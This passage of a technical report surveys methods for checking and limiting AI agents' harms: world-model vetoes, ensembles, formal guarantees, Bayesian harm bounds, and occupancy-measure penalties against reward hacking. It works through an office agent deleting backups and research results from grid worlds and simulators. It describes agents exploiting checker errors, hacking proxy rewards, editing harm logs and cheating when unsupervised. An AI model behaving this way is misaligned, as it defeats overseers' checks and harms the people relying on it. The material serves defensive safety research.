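If the agent also has ten good plans with a true impact of 2, about nine of them pass. Two in five of the plans that pass are then harmful, and if the harmful ones have a higher proxy reward, the agent will choose one of them. A loop that rejects a plan and asks for another is enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

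Real errors are seldom independent, although this example assumes they are. If the model is wrong about what one script does, it underestimates the consequences of every plan that runs the script, and an agent that has found one such plan can keep using it. Training the agent against the model's forecasts makes this worse because it reinforces any plan that passes.

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system plans or trains inside a learned model of its environment, call this *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions the model misestimates and using them to get high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

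*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found a clear case of a planner exploiting its world model's errors in a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube. The planner trained through a fixed learned model, which sometimes predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm after a missed grasp. A better search could not correct this. The remedy was to run the planner in the actual task, collect its failures, train the model on them and then retrain the planner. On the harder goals, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper does not establish when such exploitation will recur. The office firm could use the same remedy, but only on a copy of its server, because any failure on the real one could delete a database.

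Planners don't always exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on the task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences between predicted and actual returns were small, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and planned again after every step. This was one simple task, and the paper says models of other environments might be less accurate.

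*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that world models are nearly always exploitable, meaning that one policy has a higher predicted score than another but a lower real score. A small change to a policy creates such a pair if it raises the predicted score and lowers the real one. The paper shows that if no policy has a change like this, the predicted and real scores must rank all policies identically.

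If the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, any model that doesn't exactly reproduce the real ranking of policies is exploitable, unless all policies have the same score in the model or in reality. This remains true if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. The theorem also applies to a limit on harm if the score is the negative of the loss. But a model counts as exploitable even if the only reversals in its ranking are tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that a search will find them.

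### Making a learned model harder to exploit

Lowering the threshold is the simplest response to selection, but it blocks a lot of good work. The table continues the example with 1,000 harmful plans of impact 10 and shows how often a good plan of impact 2 would pass.

| Check | Chance that at least one harmful plan passes | Chance that a good plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| One model, threshold 5 | 99.8% | 93% |
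| One model, threshold 1.5 | 1% | 40% |
| One model with half the error, threshold 5 | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Highest forecast of five models, independent errors | One in 100 million | 71% |
| Highest forecast of five models, half of the error variance shared | 3% | 79% |

Halving the model's error works better than lowering the threshold and allows more good plans. If the firm cannot improve its model, it can train several and use the highest impact that any of them predicts. This combines an *ensemble* (separately trained models) with *pessimism* (acting on the worst plausible forecast).

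The benefit of using several models depends on how much their errors overlap. If five models have independent errors, a harmful plan passes only if all five badly underestimate its harm. But if the clean-up script was in none of their training data, they may all predict that it is harmless, and if their errors are identical, five models are no better than one. Five models trained on the same data with different random seeds therefore give weaker protection than models built with different data and different methods. For file operations, one of the five could be a program that analyzes the script's code to determine which files it would delete.

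Pessimism can also mean refusing to act where the model is uncertain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a 2020 method, MOReL, which changes the model so that highly uncertain transitions lead to a state the agent cannot leave. Training a policy in this model discourages such transitions. The office firm could have its agent ask a person whenever the five forecasts differ by more than a set amount. This check would miss a script if all five forecasts were wrong about it in the same way.

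A planner can also avoid situations where its world model is uncertain by staying close to familiar actions. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) looks for corrections to an existing policy by sampling action sequences centred on what that policy would do. Unusual actions would take the model outside its training data and produce errors that the planner could exploit. Sampling near the existing policy reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it. Limiting actions here makes the forecast more reliable, and a limit on consequences depends on that forecast, so a firm has reason to use both limits.

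*Shorter horizons* leave less time for errors to accumulate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a *safe horizon* for policies scored by a discounted sum of rewards, each between 0 and 1. Up to that horizon, the model and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ each. If the model's next-state error is at most $\delta$ in total variation, the safe horizon is

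$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the firm tolerates a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, so that $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. An early mistake affects the reward at every later step, so the error in the sum grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

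But a short horizon misses delayed harm, such as the emergency rule deleting the backups. Replanning after each step corrects small errors in a robot's position, but it can't restore a deleted file.

Finally, the firm can *train the world model separately from the agent it checks*. If the same training run rewards the agent for passing the check and updates the model on the agent's reports, the two can converge on false forecasts that pass. Keeping the model's forecasts out of the agent's reward also removes the training pressure to find the model's mistakes. Separate training helps less if both systems start from the same language model, because they may then misread the same scripts. An agent that can resubmit rejected plans still searches for the model's mistakes after training, so the firm should also limit the number of attempts.

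### World models with a stated guarantee

These remedies make exploitation less likely, but they don't give the firm a figure for the remaining risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee made from three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that states which results are acceptable, and a *verifier*. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it does not.

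For the office agent, the world model could be a formal description of what each command does to the files on the server. The specification could require at least one complete copy of the customer records to exist at all times. The verifier would be a program that accepts a plan only with a proof that the plan meets this requirement. If the verifier is sound, an agent could try a million plans, and a harmful one would pass only if the description of the server was wrong or the specification didn't rule out that harm. Searching harder could still exploit those errors and gaps, but it couldn't exploit chance errors in a forecast.

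Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- At level 0 there is no explicit model.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, such as a language model asked to forecast.
- Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
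- At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models.
- At level 4, there is a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws.
- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own software and a looser one of the people it deals with.

Such a guarantee bounds the probability of specified harms rather than the distance from a reference policy. If the specification covers only the customer records, an agent that keeps them safe but rewrites every other file still satisfies it. A limit on distance from the reference policy might catch this change even if nobody had listed it as a harm, provided that the outcome space includes those files. But the firm can require that the records survive without using a reference policy, so the guarantee avoids the problem of a reference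 policy that already deletes them.

The separation is not absolute, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications about what would have happened otherwise. A firm could in principle write a limit relative to a baseline as such a specification, but it would then need a model that is reliable about both the actual course of events and the baseline.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

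A formal description of a file system can be exact, but a model of customers or markets has to come from data, and several theories may fit the same data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the probability of harm without knowing which theory is true. If one of the theories being considered is correct, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than the highest probability that any of them predicts. Following the majority would not guarantee this, because most of the theories could be wrong.

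Following every conceivable theory would block every action, so Bengio and colleagues keep only the plausible ones. Each theory $i$ begins with a prior weight $P(i)$, which the data then raise or lower to give its *posterior* weight. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If $i^*$ is the true theory and $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

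$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid i)$$

at every step and for every action. This works because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The probability that its posterior weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight is at most $\delta$. The bound therefore holds even when the agent's own choices determine which data arrive.

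The bound can be very cautious. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of one in 1,000 and the firm wants the bound to hold with 95% probability. Then $\alpha$ must be below one in 20,000. If a theory with a posterior weight of one in 15,000 predicts that a script will certainly delete the database, and all the others predict no loss, the average probability of deletion is one in 15,000. The earlier veto at one in 10,000 would allow the script, but the cautious bound is 100% and blocks it.

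Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the check rejected few actions and explosions were common. For values in between, the check performed about as well as one that used the average over all theories. Even a check that used the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed each action a 10% chance of causing one, since 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

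The guarantee depends on the true theory having some prior weight, which nobody can confirm for an office, let alone for an economy. Nobody knows how to compute the posterior weights exactly at that scale either. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, and list as an open problem how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in the estimate. This brings back the selection problem the bound was meant to solve, because a search over actions can find errors in a learned approximation, whereas an exact bound holds for all actions at once, however many the agent tries.

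Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts real harm and another predicts only recorded harm. If the records have been correct so far, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough $\alpha$ both are very likely to remain on the list. If the theory of real harm counts editing the deletion log as harmful, the check can block the first attempt to edit it.

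### Can anyone model an open environment?

The main objection to this approach is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, for instance because small disturbances grow chaotically. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give three replies.

They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a plan proven to meet the specification for $n$ steps will actually meet it with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This guarantee is accurate but may be too weak to be useful. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the guarantee for a 50-step plan is only 61%. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in 100,000.

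They also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner needs to predict only what its own plan depends on, and it can adjust along the way, while a checker must also predict the side effects before they happen. The argument also doesn't cover accidents. A coding agent can delete a company's database because it understands the system badly, and the fact that it did so isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

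The most general defense of using a world model is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and the model only makes them explicit. This is correct, but some strategies assume much less. For example, a quantilizer's bound on expected cost assumes only that the environment responds to the new system as it did to the tested one.

People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. This works well for a plan that moves files, since the backups can survive whatever the staff do, but badly for an email to an important client, who could respond to almost any email by cancelling the contract.

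### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has been testing this approach since 2024 in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally aimed to use AI in fields such as energy and logistics under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". It has since narrowed these aims, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely, and £18 million once meant for training AI systems has gone to tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it expected many of the AI capabilities it needed to arrive soon without its funding.

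The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, and ARIA has dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing rapidly and cyber defence is urgent, not because modelling the world is difficult. But software is where a formal model is most likely to be accurate. Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into other formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

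The specifications that Ammann describes may limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The non-profit LawZero makes a similar comparison in its design for *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts events without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm) by more than a threshold.

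For the disaster whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the difference is 6.9. It would be the same for a rise from one in a billion to one in a million, so this guardrail measures the relative increase in a harm's probability, not the increase in expected loss. It uses a baseline, but it still covers only harms that someone has specified.

The safety argument from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues is about whether the predictor is honest. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among those that training could produce, and training doesn't favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The researchers prove, under stated assumptions, that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is small.

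The proof uses the best conclusion from the available data as its standard, even where that conclusion is false. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the ones that matter most for the office firm. Misreading one script is enough to lose the database, and an agent that keeps proposing plans may find a script that the predictor misreads, even if the predictor never deceives anyone. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless presents the predictor as the ideal guardrail for other AI systems, though it also describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions.

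Those assumptions still need testing, and LawZero has so far only proposed experiments to test the argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what the step separating facts from claims must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026).

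## Training a policy under a limit on the states it reaches

A firm with a simulator can apply a limit on consequences while it trains the agent. It runs the new policy and the reference policy many times, compares how often they reach each state, and reduces the agent's reward in states the new policy reaches far more often than the reference does. The simulator serves as the world model, so any error in it carries over into the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for this kind of limit, and in most of their simulators it worked better than a limit on actions. But it measures only how far the new policy departs from the reference, so it can block useful new behaviour as well as harmful behaviour.

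### A guarantee for a score that is only a proxy

The guarantee uses a policy $\pi$'s occupancy measure over pairs of state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the policy is in that state and takes that action at step $t$, and for 0 otherwise. If a reward $R$ depends only on the current state and action, its discounted average is

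$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same true reward, even if nobody has written that reward down. So limiting the occupancy measure can protect a goal the developer cannot specify.

The developer does need a score that is roughly right in familiar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward $\tilde R$ *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward $R$, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is $r>0$:

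$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r.$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Under this definition, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in states that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. The paper uses *reward hacking* to mean that a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

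Their Theorem 5.1 gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

To prove the theorem, let $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ be the proxy and the true reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Under that policy, the difference $\tilde Z-rZ$ has mean 0 and variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound as for expected losses, its average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Solving for the average of $Z$ gives the theorem.

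The developer can't compute the left-hand side but can maximise the right-hand side. Without the parts that don't depend on the policy, that means maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, but the penalty coefficient falls slowly, from 0.87 standard deviations of the proxy at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99.

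A penalty on the divergence between occupancy measures works in the four-state example where a penalty on the average action divergence fails. At a correlation of 0.5, the bad policy's proxy gain is 0.083 standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.028, and the penalty is 0.87 times its square root (0.166), or 0.144. This exceeds the gain, so the reference policy would score higher in training. Making the horizon ten times as long leaves the penalty almost unchanged.

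### How much improvement the guarantee allows

The theorem's right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so if training finds the true maximum, the trained policy can't be worse than the reference, but it may not be better.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. The guarantee is positive only if the gain exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that maximum. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 87% of the maximum, so nearly everything the policy changes must raise the proxy. Harmless changes that don't raise the proxy still count toward the limit. For example, rewording an email counts if the state records the wording, just as it would under a limit on actions.

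Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound is zero or less for every policy. If the new policy reaches even one state that the reference never visits, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The firm also has to estimate the correlation $r$, which it could do by having experts judge a sample of states from the tested agent's runs. By a lemma in the same paper, $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$ if the learned score's mean squared error on such states is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance. But a sample of a few hundred states will almost never contain a one-in-a-million deletion of the customer database. If the score is badly wrong about that deletion, the firm could overestimate $r$ and choose too weak a penalty.

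### From a discriminator to a penalty

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures of a complex environment exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their ratio in an algorithm they call *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization*, or ORPO. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the new policy and the reference policy in the simulator and record their states and actions.
2. Train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell which of the two policies a recorded state and action came from.
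3. Use its outputs to estimate chi-squared.
4. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward of each recorded state and action.
5. Update the new policy on the adjusted rewards with a standard reinforcement-learning method.

With equally many examples from each policy, the discriminator's ideal output $d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$. If 90% of the examples of some state come from the new policy, the ratio is 9. The average of $e^{d}-1$ over the new policy's examples then estimates chi-squared, and the adjusted reward is

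$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\Big(e^{d(s,a)}-1\Big).$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ and an estimated chi-squared of 1, a state that both policies visit equally often incurs no penalty. The penalty is 0.09 for a state that the new policy visits ten times as often, and about 10 for one that it visits a thousand times as often. Because the penalty depends on how often each policy visits the state, it can be large even when the changes in action probabilities that led there were small.

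Two adjustments keep training stable but can weaken the protection against rare disasters. First, the estimate of chi-squared leaves out the highest and lowest 1% of values. If the new policy spends 0.1% of its time in a disaster state, the estimate can miss that state, so the firm shouldn't use it to certify that a policy is within its limit. Second, the algorithm caps the penalty for any one state. In the pandemic simulator, the cap was 0.1, or 1.25 standard deviations of the proxy. The theorem treats a state that the reference policy never visits as infinitely far away, but with a cap, a large enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for reaching that state. Raising or lowering the caps tenfold barely changed the results in these simulators.

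The method also needs a lot of simulation. Training one policy for glucose control took 50 million steps (500 rounds of 100,000), not counting the reference policy's runs. If an office agent's commands took one second each, 50 million of them would take 579 days on one copy of the server, or about six days on a hundred copies.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic and diabetes simulators and in three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but every tomato looks watered to the robot when it stands in a sprinkler. The last is their chatbot, with the larger reward model again used in place of the true reward.

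The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with different random seeds, and every limit uses chi-squared. Higher rewards are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
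| Limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Limit on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| Limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Glucose control is the clearest case for limiting states. The limit on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. The limit on actions alone did not beat the reference policy at any of the 21 coefficients tested, seven with chi-squared divergence and fourteen with KL divergence.

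In traffic, the limit on actions did nearly as well as the limit on states, closing 73% of the gap compared with 84%. In the pandemic simulator, the limit on states did best but closed only 16% of the gap. The tomato result is higher than the result from training on the true reward, so the true-reward row isn't a strict upper limit.

In the traffic simulator, the limit on states alone did much worse than the limit on actions. The theorem covers a limit on states alone only if neither reward depends on the action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists acceleration as a component of both rewards in this simulator. The policy controls acceleration directly, so the theorem's condition may not hold.

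For the chatbot, limits on actions and on occupancy measures are equivalent, so they do not give separate results. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained chatbot better than the reference in 53% of comparisons in the median chi-squared run and 52% in the median KL run. In one of the five KL runs, it judged the trained chatbot better in only 12%.

### Choosing the coefficient without the true reward

For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with several coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward. A real developer can't choose a policy this way, so the table shows what each limit can achieve with ideal tuning.

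Poor tuning can remove the benefit. In traffic, the best coefficient for states and actions was 0.00004. At a quarter of that value, the median fell to −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as with no limit. In the glucose simulator, only three of the seven coefficients beat the reference.

The theorem suggests a coefficient that needs no knowledge of the true reward. If the developer knows only that the correlation is positive, the safe choice is the full standard deviation of the proxy. The paper's appendix includes this setting for the four environments other than the chatbot:

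| Training with the cautious coefficient | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Limit on actions | −1.70 | −12.39 | −74.8 | 6.14 |
| Limit on states | −2.46 | −10.73 | −57.1 | 7.95 |
| Limit on states and actions | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |

No limit performed best in every environment. The limit on actions improved little on the reference except in traffic, but it never did much worse. The limit on states and actions did much worse than the reference in glucose control. The theorem rules this out when training finds the true maximum, so either training must have missed that maximum or the estimate of chi-squared must have been wrong. A firm should therefore compare the new policy with the reference on cases that people have judged, even if it uses the theorem to set the coefficient.

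The coefficients that gave the best results were much smaller than the cautious one. For states and actions, they were a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation in traffic, glucose and tomatoes, and a fiftieth in the pandemic. By the formula, penalties this weak meet the guarantee's conditions only if the correlation is at least 0.98 in the first three environments and 0.9998 in the pandemic.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

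Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but train the policy for the worst true reward that fits it. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. For each candidate policy, an imagined adversary picks the function under which that policy does worst. The adversary's choice has an exact solution, and the problem becomes

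$$\max_\pi\;\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-g^2},$$

where $g$ is the gain in proxy reward over the reference, in standard deviations. Subtracting $g^2$ removes the part of the policy's movement that produces the proxy gain, so only the rest counts as a departure.

This gives a more accurate bound. For the bad policy in the four-state example, Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that the loss of true reward is at most 0.12 standard deviations, while the new formula equals the actual loss, 0.083. But the new bound is positive in the same cases as the old one, when $g>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Using it changes how training ranks policies but does not prove that any more policies are improvements.

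Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator gets too few updates per round to make accurate estimates, so the trained policy still visits some states that the reference never does. Additional discriminator training greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case results. However, their bound on the error in the estimated ratio shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

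They tested their method in the same five environments with five seeds each. It had the best worst-case reward and remained competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, the method had the highest average reward and the least variation.

A method trained for the worst case should do best in a worst-case comparison, so the results on sampled rewards are more informative. The worst-case figures also leave out trajectories that enter states the reference policy never visited, where the proxy is least reliable. The paper separately reports how much time policies spend in those states.

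The method still needs a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several for each environment and chose the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. Their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A developer can make this choice without knowing the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

One variant restricts the adversary to reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. It requires the developer to list the features that the true reward depends on. The restriction rules out absurd reward functions and shows which features the policy is exploiting. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training, which could also happen if a firm forgot to list its backups.

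### When no coefficient selects the intended policy

A more basic objection is that the intended policy may lie as far from the reference as the harmful one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four grid worlds, each with a way to cheat:

- **Box Moving:** the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom pays a false bonus.
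- **Absent Supervisor:** the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present.
- **Tomato Watering:** a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- **Rocks and Diamonds:** the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes the score reward rocks instead.

They trained three policies in each world. The frozen policy learned in a version of the world without the cheat, then stopped learning and served as the reference. The hacking policy learned from the visible score, and the intended policy learned from the true reward. They then asked whether any positive coefficient $\lambda$ would rank the intended policy above both others.

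Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_I$ be the visible scores of the frozen, hacking and intended policies, and let $D_H$ and $D_I$ be the distances of the last two from the frozen policy. The coefficient has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\lambda D_I< J_I-J_F,\qquad \lambda\,(D_H-D_I)>J_H-J_I.$$

The penalty coefficient must be small enough to allow the improvement and large enough to stop the hack. Suppose the office firm scores its agent by disk space freed. The tested agent frees 10 GB a week, a better agent frees 30 GB at a distance of 4 from the tested one, and an agent that deletes backups frees 90 GB at a distance of 8. The better agent gains 20 GB over the tested one, so the coefficient must be below 20/4, or 5. The deleting agent gains another 60 GB over the better one and is 4 further away, so stopping it takes a coefficient above 60/4, or 15. No coefficient meets both conditions. If the deleting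 agent were at a distance of 20, any coefficient between 3.75 and 5 would work. If it freed more space than the better agent and were no further away, no coefficient could work.

Opryshko and colleagues ran the test with ten seeds. They added randomness in two ways, because trained policies of this kind always take the highest-rated action. One version (*softmax*) gives higher-rated actions higher probabilities, and the other takes a random action 5% of the time. The table shows the share of seeds for which a suitable coefficient existed.

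| Randomness and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no coefficient was suitable for any seed in any version. Elsewhere, even when a suitable coefficient existed, it could differ from seed to seed, and the developer would still have to find it.

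The test compares only three finished policies and doesn't train any with ORPO. Training with ORPO might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference without cheating. The results also depend on how the researchers add randomness, as the jump from 0% to 60% in Box Moving shows. Opryshko and colleagues propose a rival method, so they had a reason to look for cases where ORPO's objective fails.

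A divergence depends only on how often each policy reaches each state, so two new states that are equally rare under the reference count the same if the new policy visits them equally often. The tested agent may have hardly ever compressed old logs or deleted old backups. The only other term in the objective is the proxy, which gives a higher score to whichever action frees more space. To distinguish the harmful action from the harmless one, the firm has to add information about which states are bad, for example by listing the backups as something to protect or by correcting the score.

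The choice of reference policy helps explain why the two papers got such different results with tomatoes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference on the true reward, then made it take a random action 10% of the time. Improving on it mostly meant removing this randomness, so the better policy visited states the reference already visited often. The frozen policy of Opryshko and colleagues had to learn behaviour suited to a changed world. A limit on states is therefore more promising for making a good agent more reliable than for teaching it new methods.

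### Predicting what the agent would learn

When the agent gets a surprising reward, the rival method, *Modification-Considering Value Learning* (MCVL), instead predicts how the agent would behave if it learned from that experience. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without, for 5,000 steps each in the grid worlds. It then simulates both copies and scores them with the agent's current estimates of reward. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the method discards the experience.

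Suppose the office agent deletes a backup and receives an unexpectedly high score. A copy trained on this event would delete backups more often. If the current estimates assign value to finished jobs but no extra value to deletions, that copy scores lower and the agent does not learn from the event. This keeps the event from making future deletions more likely, but it does not prevent the original deletion.

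Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. In all seven, it earned a true reward comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

Some of the success comes from freezing the reward estimates after the initial training while the policy keeps learning. This simpler method alone did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the comparison of copies clearly mattered.

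MCVL needs initial data without any cheating in place of a safe reference policy. In the grid worlds, that data came from versions of the environments without the cheat. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the cheat. If the initial estimates already reward the wrong behaviour, MCVL will let the agent learn more of it.

The simulations that score the two copies also need a world model. Most experiments ran them in the real environment, which an office firm couldn't do safely. Only Box Moving was tested with a learned model, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random exploration, and MCVL still avoided the cheat. Both copies run in the same model, so many of its errors cancel out. In Tomato Watering, the researchers supplied a model that tracked which tomatoes really had water, and without it MCVL did not prevent the hack.

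### Applying the limit to an agent that uses tools

None of these three papers reports training a language-model agent to use tools over many steps. Their language-model experiments end after a single reply, where a limit on states adds nothing. To apply such a limit to the office agent, the firm would have to build a simulated server and choose the discriminator's inputs.

Showing the discriminator whole transcripts would bring back the problem of harmless rewording, so the firm could show it only the number of backups, the number of customer records and the agent's access rights. The proof of Theorem 5.1 still works for such a list, as long as both rewards depend only on the listed variables. If the firm leaves out a variable that affects the true reward, it loses the guarantee.

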